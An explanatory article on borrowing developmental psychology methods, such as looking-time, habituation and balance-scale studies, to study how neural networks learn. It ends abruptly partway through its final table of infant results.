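# Developmental psychology methods for studying how neural networks learn

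## Developmental research methods and neural network training: the basics

Developmental psychology is the study of how people's abilities change with age, especially in infancy and childhood. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes using examples. Children and networks both gain abilities over time, and neither can reliably report what changed. Since the 1980s, researchers have used methods from the study of children to study networks. They first trained small networks to mimic how children learn particular tasks. More recently, they have also given large networks tests that psychologists designed for infants, to find out what the networks have learned and when in training they learned it.

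### Tests for learners who cannot explain themselves

Unlike adult volunteers, infants cannot follow instructions or describe what happened, so researchers rely on behaviour they can observe, such as looking and reaching (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*). A common measure is looking time, which is how long an infant looks at a display. Longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and in most tasks researchers cannot tell these apart. Looking time is also inconsistent. McMillan and colleagues, who work in ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories, warn that an effect can be solid for a group of infants while telling us little about how any one baby would respond on another day.

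Tests that require an infant to act have a different weakness, which emerged in arguments over Jean Piaget's theory. Piaget divided childhood into stages that he believed all children pass through in the same order. Each stage was a period of stable, characteristic behaviour, separated from the next by a comparatively quick reorganisation. One of his landmarks was object permanence, the belief that objects continue to exist when they are out of view. Infants under eight or nine months typically do not search for an object after watching someone hide it, and Piaget concluded that they could not represent the hidden object. As Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) recount in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower objected that young infants might just lack the motor skill to search. Developmental psychologists now call such obstacles task demands, and Hu and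 Frank (2024) apply the concept to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

Habituation is the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus, and dishabituation is the return of the response when the stimulus changes. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* (Mather, 2013) describes a classic experiment by Robert Fantz in which infants looked less and less at a repeated image relative to a new one. If looking recovers for the new image, the infant can tell the two images apart. Experimenters often repeat the first stimulus until looking falls below a set level. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the example of repeating it until the average looking time over the last three trials drops below half the average over the first three. An infant who averaged 20 seconds on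 the first three trials would see the new stimulus once the average for the last three fell below 10 seconds.

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of this procedure and compares responses to a possible event and a matched impossible one. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues (1985) showed infants of five and a half months a screen that rotated through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their looking declined. They then put a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it reached the box. In the impossible event, it made the full swing as though the box weren't there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to the full swing. When the box was out of the screen's path, the difference disappeared.

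Sceptics have long suspected that infants in such studies respond to some visual novelty and have no expectation about objects at all. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants. They calculated two differences from the same experiments:

violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

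novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

The violation effect averaged about 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect about 1.7, and they did not differ significantly once standardised. But they varied for different reasons. The violation effect was smaller in studies of older infants, while the novelty effect was larger in studies that used full habituation. This is decent evidence that the violation effect is more than a reaction to new visual detail, although one of two checks for publication bias suggested that the effect may be somewhat smaller than measured.

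### Designs for following change

All of these tests measure a learner at one moment. To study change, a researcher also has to decide whom to test and how often.

A cross-sectional design tests different learners at different ages. In one study that Mather reviews, groups aged 3.5 and 6.5 months both preferred a familiar stimulus after a short exposure and a new one after a longer exposure. Infants therefore do not always favour novelty, which matters when interpreting habituation results. A longitudinal design tests the same learner repeatedly. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* describes 45 children who took a looking-time test at 10 to 12 months and were tested at about four years old on how well they understood other people's false beliefs.

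Cross-sectional studies are quicker, but researchers must use differences between children to infer changes within a child, and a smooth average curve can describe a population while fitting hardly anyone in it. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) examined this inference across four longitudinal studies in *Beyond Structure and Change* and found that it often fails. In one of the studies, the relations among children's test scores stayed very stable over three yearly waves, yet the children who changed broadly in the first year were not the ones who changed broadly in the second.

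Even a longitudinal study can miss how an ability changes if a year passes between visits. A microgenetic design tests a learner very often while the ability is changing. Siegler and Crowley set out this approach in *The microgenetic method* (1991), and also called for close analysis of each trial to infer what produced the change. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* reports that when Siegler followed five-year-olds solving small addition problems, he identified at least eight strategies, and every child sometimes used a strategy other than their preferred one. Two widely spaced tests would probably have shown only that the children got better at adding.

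Controlled rearing fixes everything a learner experiences, so unlike the designs above, it can establish which experiences an ability needs. Researchers could not do this to a child. The closest equivalent in child research is an artificial-language experiment, such as the one in which Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) exposed eight-month-olds to invented speech, but researchers control what the children hear only during the session. The timing of experience can also matter. A critical period is a span of development in which missing or altered experience has lasting effects. The usual human example is language, which people who start late seldom master as fully as those who start in early childhood.

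### How a network learns

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, which are usually random at the start of training. The network takes an input, such as the opening words of a sentence, and calculates an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. A formula then compares this output with the correct answer and gives a single number, the loss, which is higher for worse outputs.

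An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is a gradient step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Suppose a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The step subtracts 0.01 × 2 from the weight, which moves it to 0.48. Training a large model means adjusting billions of weights this way at each of a great many steps. A full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Small networks may train for hundreds of epochs, but a large language model may process most of its text only once, so researchers tend to give its "age" in steps or in tokens (words or pieces of words).

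A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can load it later and test it as a frozen model, meaning its weights do not change during the test. A frozen language model still responds differently to different prompts.

Checkpoints make it easy to apply the designs used in child research to neural networks. Testing a series of checkpoints from one training run is a longitudinal study, and it becomes microgenetic if the checkpoints are closely spaced around the point where an ability appears. Comparing finished models of different sizes is a cross-sectional study. The problem that Demetriou and colleagues found in children is a reason for caution with these comparisons too, because a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one.

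Pretraining is the long first phase of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict raw data. Post-training covers the later phases that shape its behaviour, for instance reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) advises psychologists to compare models from before and after this tuning, because it can introduce biases. A claim about how a model develops therefore needs to specify which training phase it covers.

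For language models the most useful measurement is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/8, the word's surprisal is 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word the model treats as certain has a surprisal of 0. Pretraining a standard language model means lowering its average surprisal on the training text.

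### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Some researchers use neural networks as models of children. They train a network on something like a child's experience and compare its learning with a child's. If the two match, the way the network learns is a possible explanation of how the child learns. Others use methods from child research to study the networks themselves, which need not resemble children.

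Frank (2023) argued for using developmental psychology's methods to evaluate language models in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the argument in a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, which she summarised in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She particularly emphasises control experiments. One of her examples starts with a 2007 study in which infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a different team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, and only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the pusher. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have obscured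 what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluations rarely receive this kind of scrutiny.

A model can get better at its task while becoming a worse model of people, and the clearest evidence comes from reading. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal, so a language model's surprisal estimates can be used to predict reading times. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested models that varied systematically in size and amount of training. The fit to human reading times peaked early, after roughly two billion tokens of training. With further training, the models predicted reading times less well even as they continued to improve at predicting text.

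*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. One is that larger models predict rare words better than any human reader could, so they assign low surprisal to words that slow people down. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) draws the practical conclusion in its title. This is sensible advice for modelling readers, but bad advice for building a better language model. The readers in this research are not infants, but networks could diverge from children in the same way.

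Developmental methods can also produce clear findings about networks in areas where the networks are poor models of human learners. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that language models stay far more adaptable late in learning than people do. The paper argues that such a mismatch can be informative about humans too, since a feature of human learning that ordinary networks lack is more likely to need an innate mechanism, but it describes its own evidence for this as weak.

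### Linking a network's output to a child's behaviour

Researchers can't time a neural network's gaze as they do an infant's, so comparing the two requires a linking hypothesis, a stated assumption that connects a model's output to a human measure. One example is the assumption that a word's surprisal predicts how long people take to read it.

For violation of expectation, the usual candidate for a measure equivalent to looking time is prediction error. In a network that predicts the next frame of a video, this is the difference between the predicted frame and the actual one, for example the average squared difference between their pixels. The linking hypothesis is that higher error corresponds to longer looking. A researcher can then run the drawbridge test on the network and subtract the error on the possible event from the error on the impossible one. A positive result is treated as equivalent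 to an infant looking longer at the impossible event.

This assumption has some obvious weaknesses. A flickering light or an unfamiliar colour can raise pixel error without breaking any law of physics. Kunin and colleagues also found that visual novelty and violated expectations affect infants' looking separately, whereas a single error score combines them. Infants also sometimes look longer at what they already know, which the hypothesis does not predict. Closely matched pairs of videos help with the errors caused by irrelevant visual features, but do little to address infants' preference for the familiar.

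Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make the linking hypothesis one step of a four-stage framework in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They point out that a strong match under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another, so a claim that a network behaves like a child depends on the chosen link as well as the network. Researchers who only want a tool for studying networks don't need to relate the network's error to looking time, but they still have to assume that the gap in error reflects something the network learned about objects rather than a quirk of the pixels.

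### Why networks make attractive subjects

Despite these difficulties, networks allow experiments that are impossible with infants. Researchers can copy a network exactly, give each copy a different experience and compare the results. They can reset it to an earlier checkpoint and repeat its later training with one thing changed. They can also test a frozen model a thousand times without teaching it anything. Infants learn from the test itself, which is one reason experimenters vary the order of events from baby to baby.

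The largest advantage of studying networks is control over their experience. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) argues for networks as model learners mainly because researchers can decide exactly what goes into the training data and can bring it close to what children hear. Researchers can therefore routinely run controlled-rearing experiments, which are impossible with children.

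But this control applies fully only to networks that researchers train themselves or whose developers publish the training data, and the makers of many commercial models do not publish theirs. Freezing the weights keeps the test from altering the network, but habituation is a change that happens during the test, so a frozen network cannot habituate by learning.

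## Testing stage theories on small networks: the balance scale

The balance-scale task has the longest history of any stage test that researchers have run on neural networks. A child looks at a beam with a pivot in the middle and evenly spaced pegs on each side. The experimenter holds the beam still and puts some identical blocks on one peg to the left and some on one peg to the right. The child then predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when the experimenter lets go. (Most papers call the blocks weights, which invites confusion with the weights of a network.) Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget introduced the task in 1958. The side with the larger torque goes down, where

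torque = number of blocks × distance from the pivot

Children make systematic errors on balance scale problems. One explanation is that they follow a series of distinct rules, replacing each with a better one, which would support Piaget's view that development happens in stages. But if a network without such rules makes the same errors in the same order, the errors are weak evidence that children use them.

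### Siegler's four rules

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler sorted balance-scale problems into six types. Balance problems have the same number of blocks at the same distance from the fulcrum on both sides. In weight problems the sides differ only in the number of blocks, and in distance problems they differ only in distance. The other three types have more blocks on one side and a greater distance on the other. In conflict-weight problems the side with more blocks goes down, in conflict-distance problems the side with the greater distance goes down, and in conflict-balance problems the beam stays level.

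Siegler claimed that children use one of four rules. Here is how each would answer a conflict-distance problem and a distance problem:

| Rule | How the child decides | 3 blocks at distance 2 against 2 blocks at distance 4 | 3 blocks at distance 1 against 3 blocks at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Compares the number of blocks only | The 3-block side goes down (wrong) | Level (wrong) |
| II | Compares distance too, but only if the blocks are equal in number | The 3-block side goes down (wrong) | The side at distance 3 goes down (right) |
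| III | Considers both, and muddles through or guesses if they conflict | A guess | The side at distance 3 goes down (right) |
| IV | Compares torques | The 2-block side goes down, because 8 is more than 6 (right) | The side at distance 3 goes down, because 9 is more than 3 (right) |

To classify a child, Siegler gave several problems of each type and looked for the rule that best matched the answers, allowing for a few slips. The rules predict that children will temporarily get worse at conflict-weight problems. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) explains that children using Rules I and II always get these problems right, because the side with more blocks goes down, but children using Rule III guess and should be right about a third of the time. Only a minority of adolescents and adults reach Rule IV.

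In 1986 Ferretti and Butterfield reported that children did better when the difference between the two torques was larger. This torque-difference effect fits the rules poorly, because a child using Rule I should answer "level" whenever both sides have the same number of blocks, whether the distances are 1 and 2 or 1 and 5.

### Networks that go through the stages

Backpropagation adjusted the connection weights in James McClelland's 1989 network, which contained no rules. Schapiro and McClelland ran the network again in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale* (2009). It has 20 input units, one for each possible number of blocks (one to five) and each possible distance (one to five) on each side. At the start of training, nothing in the network indicates that the unit for four blocks stands for more than the unit for three. The block inputs feed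 two hidden units between input and output, and the distance inputs feed two others, so the network combines the two kinds of information only at the output. The answer counts as "left side down" if the activation of the left output unit is above 2/3, "right side down" if it is below 1/3, and "level" if it is in between.

The training set contained all 625 possible problems, plus nine extra copies of every problem with equal distances. These equal-distance problems made up 1,250 of the 1,750 examples, or 71%. Distance doesn't help solve them, so most of the training strengthened the network's sensitivity to the number of blocks, and its sensitivity to distance grew more slowly.

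The cut-offs make gradual change look sudden. Suppose the left unit's activation on a distance problem rises over training from 0.55 to 0.61, then to 0.66 and 0.68. The first three values count as "level", which is Rule I's wrong answer. The fourth counts as "left side down", which is Rule II's right answer, although the last rise was the smallest of the three.

The network's behaviour came to resemble Rules I, II and III in turn, but it never settled into Rule IV. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, reported that it shifted back and forth between Rules III and IV. In their trials, it could reach Rule IV only if the stages resembling Rules I and II disappeared. They also disliked having to design the separate channels for blocks and distance by hand.

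Shultz and colleagues instead used cascade-correlation, a method that adds units to a network as it learns. The network starts with no hidden units. When the error stops falling fast enough, the algorithm trains a pool of candidate units so that their activity tracks the remaining error as closely as possible. It installs the best candidate, fixes that unit's incoming weights and resumes adjusting the connections to the output. Shultz and colleagues liked the parallel with Piaget, because adjusting weights produces gradual change while adding a unit changes what the network can represent.

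Sixteen networks were trained for 300 epochs each and tested repeatedly on 24 problems. Eleven went through all four stages in order. Two reached only stage 3, and one reached only stage 2. The other two skipped from stage 2 to stage 4, and one of these later fell back. The networks added 24 hidden units in total, and 13 of these additions coincided with a quick move to a higher stage. Like children, the networks made smaller errors when the torques on the two sides differed more.

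However, the order of the stages depended heavily on the training data. Shultz and colleagues gave equal-distance problems a 90% chance of selection, and without this bias their networks skipped the first two stages. They were following McClelland's assumption that children often lift different numbers of objects but rarely place objects at set distances from a pivot. This is a guess, and McClelland later offered another reason why children might attend to weight first. He suggested that distance is more complex because it depends on the positions of both the blocks and the pivot. The networks show that the sequence can arise without explicit rules, but they don't explain why children start with weight.

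The results also depended on scoring. Some sets of answers meet the criteria for both stage 2 and stage 3, and Shultz and colleagues had counted these as stage 2. When they gave stage 3 priority and added stricter criteria from Siegler's work, few networks showed stage 2 and the most common sequence became 1, 3, 4. They had also followed each network over time, whereas the child studies they were trying to match were cross-sectional, so it was unclear whether individual children would go through the stages in such a regular order.

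### Latent class analysis

Siegler's method requires the researcher to choose the rules in advance and decide how many slips to forgive. Latent class analysis instead estimates the groups from the answers. It assumes that each child belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each problem:

P(a set of answers) = the sum, over all classes, of (share of children in the class × P(answer 1 in that class) × P(answer 2 in that class) × …)

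The analysis finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the data, and researchers compare models with different numbers of classes. For example, Jansen and van der Maas fitted three classes to one test in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). The Rule I class held 52% of the children, who each had a 2% chance of getting a distance problem right. The Rule II class held 39%, with a 90% chance, and a leftover class held 9%, with a 16% chance.

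Take a child who gets the first of three distance problems right and the other two wrong:

Rule I class: 0.52 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.010

Rule II class: 0.39 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.004

Leftover class: 0.09 × 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.010

From these answers alone, the child could equally well be a Rule I user who got lucky or a member of the leftover class. The child might instead be slightly sensitive to distance, but the method could represent that only by adding another class to this model.

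Jansen and van der Maas had already applied the method to a network in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). They analysed the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8 alongside the output of McClelland's network. The pupils' answers fell into rules, although some of these were not Siegler's and none was the correct torque rule. The latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe the network's behaviour.

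Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, applied the method to cascade-correlation networks. The networks acquired some of the rules that people use, but they seemed unable to master torque and also acquired rules that nobody had seen before. Comparing rules is a tougher test than checking the order of the stages, because two learners can get the same score in different ways.

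In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes, which researchers should discount. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) answered with new simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably. They also pointed out that networks have trouble with balance problems, which all four of Siegler's rules get right. Hofman and colleagues describe a further simulation that partly supports both sides. Estimates for classes of 20 people were imprecise, but the analysis still found the correct number of classes.

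Schapiro and McClelland complained instead that the results depend on the analyst's choices. The 2001 analysis by Jansen and van der Maas used one set of classes for a test at the start of the session and another for a later test. In that analysis, the share of Rule II users fell from 39% to 32%, even though the children's scores had gone up. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the first set of classes to both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%. With the second set, it rose from 24% to 32%.

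The critics had a stronger case about torque. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, point out that 148 of the 200 conflict problems can be solved by adding blocks and distance on each side instead of multiplying them. The conflict problem in the table above is one of these, since 2 + 4 is more than 3 + 2. The other 52 need torque, such as 3 blocks at distance 2 against 4 blocks at distance 1, where the sums are equal but the torques are 6 and 4. The 1994 networks needed 20 correct answers out of 24 to reach stage 4, and reaching it didn't prove they had learned torque.

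Dandurand and Shultz's solution was to put a torque formula among the units that a network could recruit, to mimic a school science lesson. One network learned from examples alone, and a second could recruit the formula. A third estimated confidence in the first network's answer, and the system used the second network's answer when this estimate was below 0.95. The system went through all four stages and solved problems that require calculating torque. In earlier work, ordinary cascade-correlation networks had also learned torque after long training with enough of the right problems, but Dandurand and Shultz doubt that people learn it this way because such problems are rare. Supplying the formula concedes a good deal to the view that people use explicit rules, and McClelland also accepted that people who reach Rule IV may be explicitly multiplying.

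### Catastrophe flags

The more interesting dispute is over the move from Rule I to Rule II, which children make without being taught a formula. In *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), Van Der Maas and Molenaar proposed testing for sudden change with criteria from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which a smooth change in conditions can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. For example, pressing harder on a stiff light switch does nothing until the switch snaps over, and easing off a little doesn't snap it back.

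The theory supplies a number of signs of a discontinuous change, known as catastrophe flags. Researchers have looked for five of them on the balance scale:

- **Bimodality:** scores cluster around two values, one for each rule.
- **Inaccessible region:** few or no scores fall between the two clusters.
- **Sudden jump:** a child abruptly switches rule as the problems change step by step.
- **Hysteresis:** a child switches back at a different point from the one at which they switched over.
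- **Divergence:** the two clusters separate more sharply when there are more blocks on each side.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests of this kind to a replication of McClelland's network and found no evidence of stage transitions. They also gave the network a discrimination-shift task, in which a learner masters one way of sorting stimuli and then must learn another. The results suggested that the network had learned links between particular stimuli and responses rather than a general rule. Raijmakers and colleagues concluded that networks of this type cannot reproduce the transitions that similar analyses had found in children.

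The main data on children come from Jansen and van der Maas (2001), who gave a paper version of the task to 314 children aged 6 to 10. The key part was a run of nine distance problems, in which the difference between the two distances grew and then shrank step by step. A child who begins by answering "level" shows hysteresis if she switches to the right answer when the difference reaches 4 and keeps giving it until the difference has fallen to 2. She shows a sudden jump if she switches and never goes back. She shows a graded pattern if she is right whenever the difference is 3 or more, on the way up and on the way down, which is what partial sensitivity to distance would produce.

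Seven children showed hysteresis, 26 showed a sudden jump and 11 showed the graded pattern. In a control run that changed the blocks' shade of grey instead of their distances, nine children showed a sudden jump and none showed the other two patterns. Some children evidently start to answer correctly after seeing several similar problems, even when the difference in distance isn't growing, so the 26 sudden jumps are weaker evidence than they look. Hysteresis is better evidence, but only 2% of the children showed it.

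The children's scores also showed bimodality and a partly empty region between the clusters, but not divergence. After a second experiment with 302 children, Jansen and van der Maas concluded that four of the five flags strongly supported a discontinuous change.

### Gradual change that produces the same flags

Schapiro and McClelland then gave nearly the same problems to the 1989 network. They tested ten copies at many points in training and treated each of the 560 test sessions as one child. The scores were bimodal, with relatively few between the two peaks, so a network that changes gradually can produce at least two of the flags. The network could not have shown hysteresis or sudden jumps, because the researchers froze it during the test, and a frozen network without randomness always gives the same answer to the same problem.

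They therefore made two additions. They added random noise to the input of each hidden unit, and they let the network adjust its attention to blocks and to distance as the test went on. A number called the gain controls this attention by multiplying the input to a hidden unit:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

After each problem, the program adjusted both gains as though the network's answer were correct. For example, output activations of 0.83 and 0.21 count as "left side down", for which the ideal activations are 1 and 0, so the program changed the gains to bring the output closer to those values. The connection weights stayed fixed during the test, and the gains went back to 1 before the next session.

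| Pattern | Children (314) | 1989 network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Graded | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Sudden jump in the control run | 2.9% | 0% | 0.4% |

The extended network produced all four flags that the children had shown and, like the children, did not show divergence. In *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, Thomas, McClelland and colleagues are inclined to say that the model undergoes no real phase transition, because hysteresis and many of the sudden jumps result from relatively small changes in activation.

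Schapiro and McClelland first let the network adjust its connection weights during the test, an approach they later abandoned. This produced plenty of hysteresis and sudden jumps, but it also biased the network towards one side of the scale, which made its later scores worse. Hysteresis is therefore not a reliable sign that a learner has moved up to a better rule.

Still, the match with children is weakest on large jumps, which are what the dispute is about. Of the 26 children with a sudden jump, 11 switched only when the difference in distance reached 4 or 5. In the network, 82 of the 87 sudden jumps came at a difference of 2, and none came at 4, the largest difference it was given. The tests before and after the run also show a mismatch. Among children who started with a typical Rule I score and improved, 37% went straight to the typical Rule II score, compared with 11% of the network's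 sessions. Large jumps were common among the children who changed, although they were rare in the whole sample, as Schapiro and McClelland stress. Thomas and colleagues accept that a small number of children may really have made a stage-like change.

### Do stages imply rules?

Dandurand and Shultz distinguish rule use, in which a person has a rule and applies it, from rule following, in which behaviour merely conforms to one. The case for rule use is that people's answers fall into distinct groups. *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, which Jansen and van der Maas published in 2002, reports latent class analyses of 805 participants aged 5 to 19 and concludes that children of different ages use different rules. A model with discrete steps can also produce hysteresis, sudden jumps and the graded pattern. In the one van Rijn and colleagues built, a child either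 retrieves the idea of distance or does not, and each retrieval makes the next one easier. Schapiro and McClelland note, however, that nobody had checked whether these effects occur at the same rates in the model as in children.

The torque-difference effect is evidence against rules. If a child answers "level" when the distances differ by 1 but answers correctly when they differ by 4, a rule theorist has to explain why a bigger difference would make the child change rules. A child with graded sensitivity to distance would show this pattern without changing rules. Defenders of rules say that the effect occurs only at extreme differences, but Schapiro and McClelland see accuracy rising across the whole range in the original data.

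Hofman and colleagues compared the two theories by fitting statistical versions of both to the same answers. On a paper test taken by 779 people, the rule-based model fitted best. On an online game played by 808 children, a hybrid model fitted best. It sorted children into classes but allowed the difference in torque to affect their answers within each class. The game had a 20-second limit, feedback and rewards, so working quickly may make children less rule-like. But the online players were also younger on average, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from speed or age.

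So stage-like behaviour neither implies discrete rules nor rules them out, and a network trained gradually can still change its behaviour abruptly. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) reports sudden changes of strategy in networks whose training penalised large weights. Raijmakers and colleagues' negative result may therefore apply only to the kind of network they tested.

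Researchers who study networks for their own sake can read the activations before applying any cut-off and check whether a jump in the score corresponds to a jump in the output, which was never possible with children. Some now also look for stages in how a network's loss responds to changes in its weights, without relying on test scores.

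## Habituation experiments with networks that learn during the test

In a habituation experiment, an infant looks at a stimulus less over time because the infant is learning about it. Researchers who model habituation therefore let the network's weights change with every exposure.

### From looking time to error

The reasoning comes from E. N. Sokolov's 1963 account of habituation, in which an infant compares what it sees with an internal representation of it. The infant keeps looking and updating the representation until the two match, and then its attention moves elsewhere. An unfamiliar object needs more updating, so it holds attention longer.

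An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has fewer hidden units than inputs, so it can't simply copy the input across and has to find a more compact description. A habituation experiment on an autoencoder goes like this:

1. The researcher describes each stimulus as a list of numbers and gives the network the first one.
2. The network produces its reconstruction. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the reconstruction and the input.
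3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and this repeats for as long as the exposure lasts.
4. The researcher moves on to the next stimulus, in the order that the infants saw them.
5. After the last one, the researcher measures the error on new stimuli.

Suppose a stimulus has the values 0.2 and 0.8, and the network outputs 0.5 and 0.6. The error is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. If further training brings the outputs to 0.3 and 0.8, the error falls to 0.01. As in the drawbridge example, a larger error represents longer looking.

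### Cats and dogs

The best-known application began with a puzzle that Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz reported in 1993. They showed 3- to 4-month-old infants 12 photographs of cats, two at a time, followed by a new cat next to a new dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they had formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. Infants who saw 12 dogs first did not look longer at a new cat.

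Control tests ruled out the simplest explanations. Infants had no prior preference for either animal and could tell individual cats and individual dogs apart. After seeing dogs, they preferred a new bird, so they had learned something about dogs. But the category they had formed seemed to include cats.

*A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy* (Mareschal, Quinn and French, 2000) trained autoencoders on measurements of the animals in the same photographs. The measurements covered ten features, such as leg length and nose width, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each network had ten inputs, eight hidden units and ten outputs. It trained on 12 animals of one species in pairs, with 250 weight updates per pair, because the infants had seen each pair for a fixed time. On average over 50 networks, training on cats led to a much larger error on a new dog than on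 a new cat, while training on dogs led to only a slightly larger error on a new cat than on a new dog.

If dogs are harder to learn, a fixed number of updates would leave the dog category half-formed. With infants, a looking-time cut-off guards against this problem. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that the cut-off brings all infants to a similar state before the test. Mareschal and colleagues did the equivalent by training new networks on each pair until every output was within 0.2 of its target. The asymmetry remained. After training on cats, the average error was 0.26 on a new cat and 0.45 on a new dog. After training on dogs, it was 0.35 on a new dog and 0.41 on a new cat.

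The explanation lies in the photographs. Nose width averaged 0.24 for cats (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.53 for dogs (standard deviation 0.20). Nearly every cat's nose width was within two standard deviations of the dog average, but most dogs' nose widths were more than two standard deviations from the cat average. Across all ten features, 9 of the 18 cats fell within the dogs' range, but only 2 of the 18 dogs fell within the cats' range.

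As a simplified example, suppose cats and dogs have only one feature, which ranges from 4 to 6 in cats and from 2 to 8 in dogs. Suppose also that a learner correctly reproduces any value inside the range it has seen and outputs the nearest end of that range for any value outside it.

| What the learner has seen | New cat at 5 | New dog at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats (4 to 6) | Outputs 5, error 0 | Outputs 6, error 2 |
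| Dogs (2 to 8) | Outputs 5, error 0 | Outputs 8, error 0 |

The learner that has seen cats makes a larger error on the dog than on the cat, while the learner that has seen dogs does equally well on both. A real autoencoder makes some error on every new animal, so its results are less clear-cut.

Mareschal and colleagues argue that the network adds to the explanation the photographs provide, because a different kind of learner could respond differently to the same photographs. The toy version supports this. A learner that remembered only the average would store a value of 5 after seeing either cats or dogs. In both cases, its error would be 3 on the dog at 8 and 0 on the cat at 5, so it would favour the dog even after seeing only dogs, which the infants did not do.

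### Predictions tested on infants

The researchers then used the model to predict what infants would do in new experiments. In the 2000 paper, they trained networks on either eight cats and four dogs or eight dogs and four cats. The asymmetry persisted in both the networks and 48 infants, even though seeing both species might have sharpened the distinction.

The next prediction concerned interference, in which new training can overwrite earlier learning because it changes the same weights. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002), in *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds' sequential category learning*, trained networks on 12 cats and then on four dogs. The dogs disrupted the cat category, and the error on new cats rose. In the opposite order, the cats did little harm to the dog category, because most of the cats already fell within it. Eimas, Quinn and Cowan had suggested in 1994 that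 a second category should instead help infants separate the two. Mareschal and colleagues tested 48 infants, each once before and once after seeing the second species.

French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, changed the photographs. They picked similar-looking dogs and very varied cats, so that the cats' range now contained the dogs', and the networks' asymmetry reversed. When they used a set in which neither range contained the other, the asymmetry disappeared. In the toy version, the second set corresponds to moving the dogs to between 7 and 13. A learner that has seen cats then has an error of 4 on a dog at 10, and a learner that has seen dogs has an error of 2 on a cat at 5, so each category excludes the other animal. They showed each set of photographs to 24 infants.

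The results below show the share of looking time the infants gave to the species they had seen less of, or not at all, in the first phase. A share of 50% means no preference.

| Experiment | What the infants saw | Share of looking | Significantly above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed species | 8 cats and 4 dogs | 58.3% | Yes |
| | 8 dogs and 4 cats | 47.7% | No |
| Interference | 12 cats | 57.0% | Yes |
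| | 12 cats, then 4 dogs | 46.6% | No |
| | 12 dogs | 51.8% | No |
| | 12 dogs, then 4 cats | 44.7% | No |
| Reversed ranges | 12 cats | 56.1% | No |
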